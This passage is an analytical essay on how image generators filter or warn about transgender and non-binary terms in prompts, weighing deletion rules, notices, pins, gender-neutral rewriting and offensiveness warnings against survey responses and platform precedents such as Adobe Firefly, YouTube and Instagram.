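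One survey respondent predicted that a filter would struggle to "keep up" with queer slang and to handle ambiguous words. The study's own data support the first prediction. Ungless and colleagues chose their non-binary terms from the most common answers in the 2022 Gender Census, an annual online survey. Their list therefore omits "agender", which six of their 35 respondents selected to describe themselves, and "genderfluid", which three selected. A filter built from the list would miss both terms while deleting "nonbinary".

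However many words a developer blocks, people who want degrading pictures can find others. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* acknowledges that users often get around a block on hateful terms with alternative wording. Users with harmless aims do this too. One of the artists in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* found that DALL·E 3 rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", so she used that term to make her picture. Unless the blocklist also covers the terms pornography uses for trans women, it will stop "transgender woman at a wedding" and allow a cruder request.

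A language model that classified each word in context would avoid most of these mistakes. It would not filter the vase example, and it might recognise new slang. But this could be worse for the people whose terms are filtered, because a word list misses some of those terms and lets their requests through.

### The words that Adobe Firefly removed

Adobe has used this mechanism on other words. When people tested its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023, it sometimes removed part of a prompt and generated pictures from the rest. It displayed a notice that one or more words might not meet the user guidelines "and were removed". Adobe gives the example of "Vanna White dancing". Firefly suppressed the American television presenter's name because she is famous, and generated pictures of "a woman dancing". It evidently replaced the name with a general description, since deleting the name would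 have left only "dancing". A filter that ignored non-cisgender terms would similarly reduce "transgender woman" to "woman".

The notice didn't identify the removed word. In a thread on Adobe's user forum, *P: Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023), one tester described deleting "Gundam", "Diablo", "Eldritch" and "Occult" from a prompt and getting the same notice again. Another had asked for a traveller admiring a sunflower on a "desolate" moon and couldn't find anything offensive in the sentence. Some users suspected that the filter matched parts of words. One was sure it had rejected "Shogun" because the word contains "gun", but said it also rejected "bushido", which that theory doesn't explain.

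An Adobe employee told users in April 2023 that the company had chosen not to show the filtered words. The employee said that showing them might encourage people to test the limits one word at a time, but accepted that it would also help users fix their prompts. Secrecy makes some sense for a list of slurs, but it would do little to protect a rule about gender, because anyone could discover the rule by typing "transgender woman" a few times and looking at the results.

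Complaints led employees to announce within weeks that they were taking "ominous" and "brutalism" off the list. A wheelchair user who wanted a sticker for the chair also complained, because Firefly had removed "handicapped" from the prompt "the handicapped symbol on a sticker". The user said that this felt like discrimination, since they had to use the word every day. An employee replied that Adobe had flagged it as potentially derogatory and that internal teams would discuss the complaint. A second wheelchair user wrote that the word wasn't derogatory in itself and that Firefly needed to allow it.

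This is the closest known parallel to the rule that Ungless and colleagues described. A company removed the word "handicapped" to protect disabled people, and some of them objected that the word was theirs. But many other disabled people find it offensive, whereas "transgender" is the ordinary respectful term.

The forum complaints don't show that Firefly ever removed a gender-identity term. The nearest case is "drag queen", which names a kind of performer, not a gender identity. Adobe says in *Building with everyone is just building better* that early versions of Firefly supported prompts such as "drag queen in outer space" inconsistently or blocked them entirely, but blocking a prompt is different from removing a word from it. Adobe recognised that the failure could lead to erasure, so its team compiled prompts about gender identity and trained the model on them. It later published a grid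 of varied pictures for "a photo of queer couple", so by then, at least, Firefly was accepting "queer".

### The erasure argument

Many survey respondents wrote that silently ignoring their terms would lead to erasure and "othering", which means treating people as outsiders. Interviewee A told Ungless that "not being represented is a way to quash us" and to try to drive the community out of existence. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

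1. A user asks for a picture of someone from a particular group.
2. The generator draws other groups when users name them.
3. The rule deletes this group's name, and the generator draws the norm in its place.
4. The service doesn't tell the user.
5. So this group, unlike others, cannot appear in a picture because someone asked for it, and users may not even realise that.

The first premise is true of most requests, but it also covers people with bad motives. Few respondents would mind if those people could not get their pictures. The argument is about everyone else who types the word.

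The second premise is weaker. Generators depict many groups badly, and some identity terms, such as the "non-binary couple" that Vonderhaar and colleagues requested, hardly affect their output. Deleting such a term changes little at first. But if the developer later switched to a better generator, the rule could go on deleting the term, and nobody outside the company would see the improvement. The developer would also lose user feedback. Adobe began its work on "drag queen" after people complained on social media about a failure they could see. Users have much less to complain about when a rule silently deletes the term and they get an attractive picture of someone else.

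The third premise is the most interesting philosophically, but viewers assume a woman is cisgender unless something suggests otherwise. Still, a trans woman can look like any other woman, so the smiling woman with the dog could be trans, and it seems odd to say that the rule has erased her. I think many readers would find this argument persuasive for a single portrait. Some respondents did too, up to a point. They liked the idea of showing identity without relying on how a person looks.

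If only the person who made a picture knows that it depicts a trans woman, the picture doesn't show anyone else that trans women stroke dogs and attend corporate events.

Identity words are also users' main tool for getting past a generator's defaults. One artist in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* tried 24 times to generate "intimacy" with DALL·E 3 and never got a same-sex couple. He compared this to the "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented", and said that queer people have to adjust their prompts to be seen. That adjustment stops working under the deletion rule. A user could instead describe a body, such as a woman with stubble and broad shoulders, but that would reproduce the stereotype that made the pictures objectionable.

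Interviewee A's remark goes further than the argument needs. A developer who deletes "transgender" to avoid pornography isn't trying to drive anyone out of existence, and one generator is a small part of what people see. The argument's five steps depend only on what the rule does. How much harm the rule causes is unknown, because the study recorded what people feared and did not measure how missing pictures affected anyone.

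### Is no picture better than a degrading one?

A defender of the rule can accept all of this and reply that the alternative is worse. Annotators saw actual or implied nudity in 12% of the 2022 images for trans terms. If a service returns four images per prompt and each has an independent 12% chance of nudity, the chance of at least one such image is

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40.

Images from the same prompt resemble each other, so the true figure was probably lower. Even so, a trans woman who wanted a picture of someone like herself would have run a substantial risk of getting soft pornography, and she might well prefer to get no image.

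However, the rule gives her a picture of somebody else rather than no picture. The objection is a better argument for refusing the prompt, or for checking finished images and withholding the bad ones, than for substituting a cisgender woman.

The rule also removes the acceptable pictures along with the degrading ones. Suppose that a share q of the pictures is degrading, that each of these does harm h, and that each acceptable picture has value v. Deleting the word is worthwhile only if

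q × h > (1 − q) × v.

With q at 0.12, a degrading picture would have to be more than seven times as bad as an acceptable one is good. If cartoons and crude stereotypes also count as degrading, q might be 0.5, and the two would only have to be equal. The calculation is crude because it treats the substitute picture as harmless, which respondents denied, and because nobody has a current value for q. Still, a defender of the rule has to show that degrading pictures are common enough and bad enough to outweigh the acceptable ones. That case was strongest for the worst generators of 2022, and it weakens as the pictures improve.

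### The unequal rule

Respondents could have objected to the missing picture, the unequal treatment or the concealment, and the silent rule combines all three. The rule deletes "latinx", which produced the most realistic images in the 2023 results, but keeps "cisgender", which also led to some nudity. Those results don't fit a defence that a developer might offer for the unequal treatment, that the rule deletes whichever words produce bad pictures.

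A list based on the generator's output might include "cisgender", leave out "latinx" and change whenever the developer updated the generator. The rule that respondents rated instead selects words by whom they describe, so the charge of othering seems fair even if the developer meant well.

Unequal treatment can't be the whole complaint, though. If a service refused to draw both trans people and nurses, the treatment would be more even, but a trans user would still have no picture. The two variants in the survey help separate the other parts of the complaint, because each changes the silent rule in only one way.

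### Adding a notice

In the first variant, the service still ignores non-cisgender terms but tells users in a message that it does so "to avoid harmful misrepresentation". A user who sees the message knows about the filtering, so they won't mistake a cisgender bride for the generator's version of a trans one, and can complain or try another service.

Software can change any prompt in the background, as Semafor's *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* points out. Most users wouldn't object if it added soft lighting they hadn't mentioned. But removing a person they did mention overrides their choice, so there is a strong case for telling them.

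In their written answers, respondents preferred a notice to no notice, but many said that it left the same problems of erasure and reduced functionality, and some called it a "cop out". Their criticism is fair, because the trans shop owner who needs a picture for an advertisement still doesn't have one. Also, only the person who typed the prompt sees the notice. Once that person posts the picture elsewhere, other people see a cisgender woman and no explanation.

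The example of Firefly suggests that the wording would matter a great deal. If its 2023 notice had appeared under the portrait with the dog, the user would have learned that some word might not meet the guidelines, and could reasonably have suspected "stroking". If she had worked out that the word was "transgender", she would have learned that the company regarded her identity as a possible violation. The message in the survey at least attributes the fault to the generator. It is also more honest than Firefly's, since it names the kind of word the service ignores.

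### Adding a flag or pin

The second variant ignores the term when drawing the person, then adds a flag, pin or other symbol to indicate gender diversity. Some respondents saw potential in this because the person's face or body would no longer have to convey their identity. A trans woman could look like any other woman and wear a small badge. This avoids the beards and muscular bodies in the DALL·E 2 pictures while still reflecting part of the user's request.

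Others objected to labelling queer people at all. The woman at the corporate event has to wear a pin, while her cisgender colleagues don't, and many trans people would never tell their colleagues that they are trans. The pin also repeats a stereotype that generators already produced without any rule, and a rule would add it every time. When an artist in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* made six pictures of "a queer person" with DALL·E 3, five of the six figures had rainbow clothing or pins. Another artist, looking at 18 pictures from the same prompt, joked that anyone wearing enough rainbows must be queer.

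A pin is also a poor substitute for the missing word. Friends and relatives of trans people wear trans pride pins too, so viewers may take the woman for a supporter. If the service used one general symbol for "gender diversity", a genderqueer person and a trans man would get the same badge, and it is hard to see what symbol it should add for "latinx" or "two-spirit". If the developer inserts the symbol by adding "wearing a transgender pride pin" to the prompt, that brings back the word "transgender" and whatever the generator associates with it. Pasting a badge onto the finished picture avoids that problem but visibly labels the person shown.

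Some respondents suggested letting users add pins and symbols after seeing the picture. The result would look similar to the second variant, but the user would decide whether the woman with the dog wears any pins or symbols.

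## Ignoring all gender-identity terms

A developer could respond to the charge of unequal treatment by filtering out all gender-identity terms. The software would remove "woman", "man" and "cisgender" as well as "transgender", and a thorough filter would also remove gendered pronouns. The prompts "a transgender woman" and "a man" would then both reach the generator as "a person". Respondents in the 2023 survey rated this rule 2.5 out of 7 on average, half a point higher than the selective rule, which ignores only non-cisgender terms.

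The survey form described a model that ignores the words, but simply deleting them wouldn't work. Removing "transgender" from "a transgender woman" leaves a usable phrase, but removing "woman" as well leaves only "a". The software has to insert a replacement, most obviously "person". The prompts below follow templates that Ungless and colleagues used in their image analysis.

| Prompt | Selective rule | All-terms rule |
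|---|---|---|
| Transgender woman at a corporate event | woman at a corporate event | person at a corporate event |
| Nonbinary person at a corporate event | person at a corporate event | person at a corporate event |
| Man at a corporate event | No change | person at a corporate event |
| Portrait of a smiling woman stroking her dog lying on couch | No change | Portrait of a smiling person stroking their dog lying on couch |

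A trans woman is worse off under the all-terms rule, because the selective rule leaves "woman" in her prompt. Both rules produce the same text for a non-binary person.

The all-terms rule has one practical advantage over a selective list, which is that it makes mocking trans women harder. Someone who wants to do so can avoid every word on a selective list by typing "a man in a dress". The all-terms rule would change that to "a person in a dress", and the generator would probably draw a woman. A determined user could still get around the rule by asking for physical features such as stubble.

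### Where the list would stop

Several respondents mentioned lost functionality, and some thought the rule would be difficult to implement. Even in English, words such as "bride", "waitress" and "grandfather" indicate gender, as do most first names. A developer would have to decide whether "a trans bride" should become "a bride" or "a person getting married", and what to do if the user also mentioned a wedding dress.

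Gender terms are even harder to ignore in languages whose nouns have a grammatical gender. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested prompts in French, German, Italian and Russian. For nouns that describe people by personal traits and are masculine in French, DALL·E 3 drew men 34% of the time when the prompt was in English and 75% when it was in French. Feminine French nouns had no such effect on DALL·E 3. A developer can't easily substitute a neutral French noun, since even "personne" ("person") is feminine.

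### Fairness through unawareness

The rule applies an old idea from research on automated decisions, called fairness through unawareness. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define it as requiring that an algorithm not explicitly use protected attributes, such as race, to make a decision. They grant that it has a "compelling simplicity", but use a car insurance example to show how it can go wrong.

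Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by the colour of the car will overcharge that group. Including race in a simple linear model would correct the error. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) similarly concludes that hiding a trait reduces explicit bias, but other details, such as where someone lives, can still reveal the trait.

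If a generator ignores all gender-identity terms, the job title in a prompt can strongly influence the gender of the person it draws. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* found that when prompts gave a job but no gender, five generators drew women in about 96% of the usable pictures of nursing jobs and about 1% of those of construction jobs. Under the all-terms rule, a user who asked for a female builder would almost always get a man, and one who asked for a male nurse would almost always get a woman. The rule would rarely change the result for a user who wanted a male builder.

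The comparison with insurance also understates the problem with the rule. Drivers don't ask an insurer to take their race into account, and an insurer that ignores it can still give them a quote. Someone who types "woman" has asked for a picture of a woman, so a generator that ignores the word has not followed the request.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fair treatment sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups alike. An image generator with the all-terms rule would do very well on a test of that kind. The 2023 image analysis, for example, compared nudity rates for "transgender woman" and "woman". The rule would change both terms to "person", so the rates would match apart from chance, even though the generator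 would be no better at drawing trans women.

### What generators draw when the prompt omits gender

The large-scale analysis comes close to testing the all-terms rule, though it had a different purpose. It used 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, each beginning with "a person", and variants with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". Each of the five models produced 200 pictures per prompt. Apart from a few stray words such as "son", these are the kind of prompts a generator would receive under the all-terms rule, whatever the user had typed.

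Men were the default, except in stereotypically feminine scenes such as baby care or shopping. The model used to label the pictures classified only about one figure in 17,000 as "nonbinary".

That label reflects a figure's appearance, not an identity. The researchers checked the labelling model against 229 photographs that people had labelled, and it got 228 right, but the only options were "female", "male" and "unclear", so nobody knows how well it recognises people whom a viewer would take to be non-binary. The researchers also never prompted for a non-binary person, so the result can't show how the models respond to such a request. It does suggest that, by default, these models almost never draw anyone who looks distinctly non-binary.

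An older study, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023), found a similar pattern. It compared Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of particular genders, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. The average score was 0.64 for "a man", 0.59 for "a woman" and 0.41 for "a person of nonbinary gender". The nonbinary score may be low partly because the pictures of non-binary people were odd or stereotyped, since the score falls if either set is unusual.

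The gender that commercial generators show by default can depend on which neutral word the developer picks. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested four phrases on two products that were current in January 2026, generating 400 pictures for each phrase on each product. Software then classified every face as a man's or a woman's, with no other option.

| Phrase | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
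|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

With the Gemini model, a user who asked for "a man" under the all-terms rule would get a woman 99 times out of 100. With OpenAI's model, using "a human being" as the replacement would produce images of men nearly every time, while "someone" would produce mostly women. The developer who chose the replacement would in effect be choosing a gender for all users, perhaps without realising it. Some survey respondents predicted this when they worried about the model "defaulting" to a single gender.

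### An equal rule with unequal costs

For users who want a picture of a particular group, the rule's cost is roughly

n − d,

where n is the share of pictures that show the group when the prompt names it, and d is the share that show it by default. If a generator already draws men by default, then n and d are close together for men and the rule costs them little. For a group that never appears by default, the rule takes away everything that naming it would have achieved.

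In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen-Image generator on 1,831 scenes. Without any request, 52.5% of pictures showed the stereotype for the scene and 5.4% showed its opposite. Explicit requests raised the share showing the stereotype to 72.0% and the share showing the opposite to 48.1%. If the generator ignored those requests, users who wanted the stereotype would therefore get it about 20 percentage points less often, and users who wanted the opposite would get it about 43 points less often.

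The gap between those two harms would probably be narrower for everyday prompts, because the researchers deliberately kept scenes in which Qwen-Image had a stereotyped default. In scenes where none of the unprompted pictures showed the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. Only 370 of the scenes concern gender, and most of the rest concern race or professions. Adding "woman" also sometimes has no effect. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew men when the prompt said "a woman mover", so a rule that deleted "woman" from that prompt would do no further harm.

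Could a developer keep the rule and fix the defaults? Suppose that pictures of "a person" came to mirror a population in which half the people are women and one in a hundred is recognisably non-binary. If the service returned four independent pictures per prompt, a user hoping for a woman would get at least one with probability

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94.

For a user hoping for a non-binary person, the probability would be

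1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04.

Ignoring all gender-identity terms would address the complaint about a single default gender. It would do little about erasure, which respondents also raised, because members of small groups need these terms far more than members of large groups do.

### Why respondents disliked it slightly less

Ungless and colleagues don't explain why the all-terms rule scored half a point higher than the selective one. The images are probably not the reason, since most respondents described themselves as non-binary and both rules reduce "nonbinary person" to "person". The difference for them is that under the all-terms rule, terms for cisgender people are ignored too. This suggests that some respondents objected to being singled out as well as to being missing from the images. Being singled out seems to have been the smaller complaint, though, because the all-terms rule still scored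 very low, at 2.5.

Trans women and men might rank the rules the other way round. The selective rule would still give a trans woman a picture of a woman, while the all-terms rule might give her a picture of a man. Few trans women, and perhaps even fewer trans men, took part in the survey, so the half-point advantage could shrink or reverse in a different sample, and it could also be due to chance.

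Some respondents may have liked the idea of leaving gender out. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, some non-binary participants appreciated that ChatGPT's answers to "person" prompts made no gendered assumptions, although many found the answers "neutered". A story about "a person" need never mention gender, but a photorealistic portrait usually gives viewers enough to guess the person's gender.

Respondents might also have reasoned that the all-terms rule wouldn't last. If "a man in a suit" kept producing women, a large share of a service's users would complain, and the developer would have a strong commercial reason to drop the rule. The selective rule affects far fewer people, so it could stay in place for years.

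### Two gender words that Google removed

Google has twice removed gender words from its products, and a defender of the all-terms rule might cite both cases as precedents. The first case, in 2018, involved Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail. A Google research scientist had typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software had suggested a question about meeting "him". *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that it suggested "her" for a nurse. The team tried several workarounds, then blocked gendered pronouns from the suggestions. A product manager said in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'* that this affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the software would have made a suggestion.

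In 2020, Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, a service that tags the contents of pictures. The company told VentureBeat that nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a researcher who had studied such services at the University of Colorado Boulder, welcomed the decision. In his team's tests, commercial systems correctly classified more than 95% of cisgender men and women but misclassified trans men as women 38% of the time. Biometric Update reported that the systems misclassified every non-binary or genderqueer person. The team had found its test photographs on Instagram through hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary, so it compared the software's labels with the words people use for themselves.

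In both cases Google stopped its software from guessing. Gmail users could still type "him" or "her" themselves. The all-terms rule would override the user, who knows which gender they want in the picture.

"Person" is a correct label for anyone in a photograph, however they identify, but an image generator has to produce a particular face, body and set of clothes, and these will usually look like a man's or a woman's. The all-terms rule would therefore replace a gender the user had stated with a guess, which is the practice Google was trying to end. A closer equivalent to the Gmail change would stop the prompt-rewriting stage from adding "male" to "an investor" but keep "trans woman" when the user had written it.

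*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict between two harms in image tagging. Tags such as "man" and "woman" can reify social groups, which means treating changeable, disputed categories as natural and fixed. They can also deny people the chance to identify themselves. Dropping the tags avoids this and makes vulnerable people less visible to anyone who might target them, but it can also erase them. In the paper's example, a picture of women suffragists marching is tagged "people", "walking" and "street", which is accurate but leaves out that these are women campaigning for the vote. Ignoring all gender-identity terms would have much the same effect on a request for "women marching for the vote".

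Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on who will use the tags. A social media company might drop some of them to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people. Developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than sometimes getting a tag wrong. Image generation is closer to the second case, because the user needs the word to get the image they want. When someone types "nonbinary person" to get an invented figure, no real person is at risk of being mislabeled, so dropping the term also lacks its main benefit.

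The all-terms rule would still prevent one kind of reification, because a generator that never receives the word "nonbinary" can't keep reinforcing the idea that non-binary people have pink hair. But its default pictures would also shape users' ideas of what people look like. In Balestri's test, software classified more than 96% of the figures as white and estimated their average age at 26.5 in one product and 31.7 in the other.

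## Attaching offensiveness warnings

A developer who doesn't want to overrule users can leave the prompt alone and attach a warning to the picture. Given "transgender woman at a corporate event", the generator draws what it normally would, and the service displays a notice beside the result. This avoids erasure insofar as the generator can draw trans women. It is also simple to implement, since the software only has to detect a word and display a sentence.

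In their 2023 survey, Ungless and colleagues described a model that follows the prompt but adds a warning "that the output might be offensive". They didn't show respondents the warning's wording or specify what would trigger it, and both greatly affect what a warning communicates.

### What the warning is about

A warning can be about the generator, the particular picture or the people in it. The wordings below are invented examples.

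| What the developer means | A clear wording | When it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The generator often errs | "This generator often draws transgender people as stereotypes." | Until the generator improves |
| The picture contains nudity | "This picture contains nudity." | For any picture with nudity, whoever is in it |
| The subject may offend | "This picture shows a transgender person, which may offend some viewers." | Whenever such viewers exist |

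Few developers would print the last of these, but a short notice such as "This image may be offensive" could have any of the three meanings, and the reader has to guess which one the developer meant. Suppose a user types "a nurse at work" and gets a picture with no notice, then types "a transgender nurse at work" and gets a similar picture of a smiling, fully dressed nurse with the notice. Nothing in the picture looks offensive, and the user knows nothing about the generator's error rate. The only change to the prompt was the word "transgender", so the natural conclusion is that the company thinks trans people are offensive.

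The word "offensive" also doesn't specify who would be offended. The developer may be thinking of trans people who would find a stereotype insulting, but a developer who wanted to protect people who dislike seeing trans people at all could use the same warning.

More specific wording doesn't solve the problem if the identity term still triggers the warning. Of the 2022 images for trans terms, 12% showed nudity. If all of them had carried the warning "This image may contain nudity", about 88% of the warnings would have been on images without any. A user who saw a few of these warnings might well conclude that the company expects trans people to be naked.

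In the abstract of their own paper, Ungless and colleagues warn readers that many of the images "are offensive and contain implied nudity" and explain that the images illustrate potential harms. They do not warn readers that the paper is about transgender people.

### The stigma argument

Some respondents felt strongly that a warning on every image would suggest that "transness itself was offensive". Interviewees worried that the public would associate non-cisgender people with offensiveness warnings or maturity labels (age ratings like those on films), and that this would affect how people see the community.

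Critics of these warnings argue that if software attaches one whenever it finds an identity term, a picture of a trans woman stroking her dog gets the same notice as a pornographic picture. They say users repeatedly see the warning on images of that group, rarely see it on images of anyone else, and eventually come to think of the group as something that calls for a warning.

A simple way to measure the pairing is to take the share of the group's pictures that carry a warning and subtract the share for everyone else. With an identity trigger, the difference is

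100% − 0% = 100 percentage points,

which is the largest possible. A perfect nudity detector would have labelled 12% of the 2022 pictures for trans terms and 8% of those for explicitly cisgender terms, a difference of only 4 points.

The survey description didn't tie the warning to identity terms. A service could put "AI-generated pictures may be offensive" on everything it produces, including pictures of cisgender men, without singling anyone out. Respondents seem to have assumed that the warning would target their own terms, which was reasonable because the form had asked how models should handle non-cisgender identities.

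How often the public would see the warning and image together depends on where the warning appears. If it appears only on the service's page, its main audience is the person who typed the prompt, who may well be trans. If the warning were stamped onto the image, everyone who later saw the image would see it too.

The claim that a warning would make viewers think worse of the group is a prediction. Ungless and colleagues did not show viewers the same portraits with and without a warning and compare their attitudes afterwards, though such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

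### Platforms that treated LGBTQ material as sensitive

The earlier parts of the argument have better evidence, because social media companies have already treated LGBTQ material this way, sometimes by accident. YouTube's Restricted Mode is an optional setting that hides mature videos, mainly for schools, libraries and families. In March 2017, LGBTQ users complained that it was hiding their videos (Gajanan, 2017, *YouTube Changes Restricted Mode After Backlash for Blocking LGBTQ Videos*). The setting relied on user reports, age restrictions and unspecified "other signals", according to a Google page quoted in *YouTube Is Investigating Claims it Blocked LGBTQ Videos in Restricted Mode* (Shen, 2017). One affected channel made videos about gender for children.

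YouTube initially defended the setting, saying that some videos about "health, politics and sexuality" might not appear. PinkNews' *YouTube defends decision to hide LGBT videos after move outrages users* (2017) collected reactions, including one user's conclusion that YouTube "genuinely thinks the word gay is considered sensitive content". A month later, YouTube had changed its position, writing in *An update on Restricted Mode* that the setting should not filter videos because of someone's gender identity or sexual orientation. It had also fixed an engineering fault, which made another 12 million videos available, "including hundreds of thousands featuring LGBTQ+ content".

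That phrase covers about 2% to 8% of the total, so most of the wrongly hidden videos were not about LGBTQ people. We can't tell from these figures whether the fault affected LGBTQ videos disproportionately without knowing what share of all YouTube videos had LGBTQ content. The episode is better evidence of how people interpret a label. The user PinkNews quoted took a filtering decision as the company's opinion of a word, and respondents expected people to interpret warnings the same way.

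Instagram's case is closer to a warning triggered by an identity term. User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported in 2025 that the app had hidden posts with #trans, #nonbinary, #queer and dozens of similar hashtags from anyone using the sensitive content filter, which was on by default for teenagers. A teenager who searched for one of these words got a blank page and a prompt to read about the restrictions, which explained why the app hides "sexually explicit" material. Because no posts appeared, the explanation seemed to be about the word itself.

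The restrictions lasted for months, until User Mag asked about them and Meta, which owns Instagram, lifted them. A spokesperson called them a mistake and said the company doesn't consider LGBTQ+ terms sensitive, so good intentions evidently weren't enough to prevent it.

In May 2024, X, formerly Twitter, deliberately began showing such a warning to people who tried to post "cis" or "cisgender" from its mobile app. A full-screen notice warned that their post contained language that "may be considered a slur by X", as Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *X users have accounts restricted for using the term 'cisgender'*. The company's owner, Elon Musk, had declared the words slurs the year before. The Advocate pointed out that the Canadian census uses these categories and that the American Psychological Association lists the terms in its glossary. In this case, users were right to take the notice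 as the company's objection to a word many of them considered neutral.

YouTube and Instagram also hid people's work, which a warning on a generated picture wouldn't do. But the warning would be worse in another way, because an image service would be labelling its own product rather than other people's posts. A vague warning would let the service blame the people depicted for its own bad picture.

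### Maturity labels

American television regulators are considering labels similar to the maturity labels that interviewees feared. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) asked the public whether programmes rated as suitable for children should get a different rating, or a description, if they contain "gender identity themes". The existing system uses letters to mark suggestive dialogue, coarse language, sexual situations, violence and fantasy violence. These letters describe what characters say and do, whereas a gender-identity label could apply to a cartoon just because one of its characters is non-binary.

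Supporters present the label as information. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, stressed in its comment to the regulator that Congress wanted parents to have timely information about programmes (EPPC, 2026). Parents may reasonably want to choose when to discuss a subject with their children, and some could even use the label to find programmes with trans characters. But for the 47 House Republicans who asked for labels, the label would be a warning about the subject. They claimed that children were being "indoctrinated with radical gender ideology", as Winslow (2026) reported in *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*.

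Senator Ed Markey (2026) objected that the FCC's questions "single out gender identity for special government scrutiny". In a letter from 68 members of Congress, the Congressional Equality Caucus (2026) argued that the FCC has no authority to prescribe ratings. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, analysed the public comments and found that 80% rejected the labels, according to Out's *Trump's FCC wants to put warning labels on LGBTQ+ TV shows* (2026). The commenters were not a random sample, so this figure doesn't measure public opinion. In September, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, still described the issue as parents' right to know, as Jacobson (2026) reported in *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*.

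This dispute affects how people would read a vague notice on a generated picture. If a portrait of a trans woman carries the notice "may be offensive", someone who knows that politicians want to label trans characters on children's television is more likely to take it as a judgement about her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted much of the stigma argument in a related case, *Values of the European Union* (2026). In April 2026 it ruled that a 2021 Hungarian law breached EU law. The law prohibited or restricted minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or a gender identity different from the one assigned at birth. The court objected that the law treated every such portrayal as harmful to children, "whatever its specific content", and so stigmatised the people portrayed. It also found that the law's title, which refers to people convicted of paedophilia,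 associated LGBTQ people with those offenders and was likely to increase the stigma. The court made a legal judgement without measuring anyone's attitudes, and restricting access is much more severe than displaying a notice.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta*, Ćapeta (2025) advised the court that Hungary already had rules to protect children from pornography, so the additional rule could only affect portrayals of ordinary LGBTQ lives. Similarly, if an image service already labels all nudity, an extra nudity warning triggered by "transgender" would add labels only to pictures without nudity. The developer could reply that the extra warning is about stereotypes, but then its text would have to mention stereotypes.

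### What content warnings do to viewers

Even if a warning carries no stigma, it is useful only if it helps the people who see it. Psychologists have tested this with trigger warnings, which tell people that what they are about to read or watch may distress them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of the available experiments. In an earlier preprint, Bridgland and colleagues (2022) found 12 reports that met their criteria.

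Warnings reliably made people more uneasy before they saw negative material, but didn't change how they felt about it once they saw it. Warnings either had no effect on whether people looked or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look, which Flinders University's *Trigger warnings generating 'pandora effect'* (2023) attributes partly to curiosity. Yet in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to.

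These results suggest that warnings are a poor way to protect users from pornographic output. A picture would probably upset them as much with a warning as without one, and the warning might attract some viewers.

The research's implications for stigma are less clear. The experiments used distressing material, unlike an image of a clothed trans woman at a corporate event. They measured viewers' feelings, learning and avoidance, not their opinions of the people shown. Most research on trigger warnings also concerns classrooms, and *The use of trigger warnings on social media* found little about their effects on platforms. Still, the increase in unease is suggestive. Someone who reads "may be offensive" before seeing a portrait might look at the woman in it with some apprehension and could come to associate that feeling with her, or they might just be annoyed with the company.

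A trigger warning comes before the material so that people can decide whether to continue, but the survey described a warning included with the picture, which the user might already have seen. A service could instead blur the picture until the user clicks. Participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* thought that blurring and warnings let people choose what to see, but that a warning had to be specific about its subject to be effective. They also distinguished between images of fresh injuries and healed scars, because censoring scars could increase stigma. Although being trans is nothing like an injury, the distinction between a harmful scene and someone's ordinary appearance also applies to images of trans people.

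### The respondents who accepted a warning

Respondents were often scathing about the survey's filters. In Queer in AI's *Don't ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023), Eddie Ungless recalled them asking "why on earth would you think this is a good idea?" The article groups warning labels with other "halfhearted fixes" and reports that respondents felt omission or warnings would make their identities taboo or invisible.

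Ratings of the offensiveness warning had two peaks, which suggests that opinion was divided. The second peak, at "slightly satisfied", could be due to chance, because only 35 people were spread over seven possible ratings. But some of the written comments accepted a warning as an interim solution, which makes a real division more likely.

A warning has advantages as a stopgap. A non-binary user still gets a picture of a non-binary person and can decide whether it is good. The developer can remove the warning in minutes once the generator improves.

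Respondents who said that a warning wasn't a "real" solution could still have agreed with this, since a stopgap doesn't have to solve the problem. A warning doesn't change a stereotyped face or an undressed body, and a shop owner can hardly use an advertisement with "may be offensive" printed on it. The two groups may have disagreed mainly about how long "interim" would last, and a developer who can reduce complaints with a one-sentence warning has less reason to pay for retraining.

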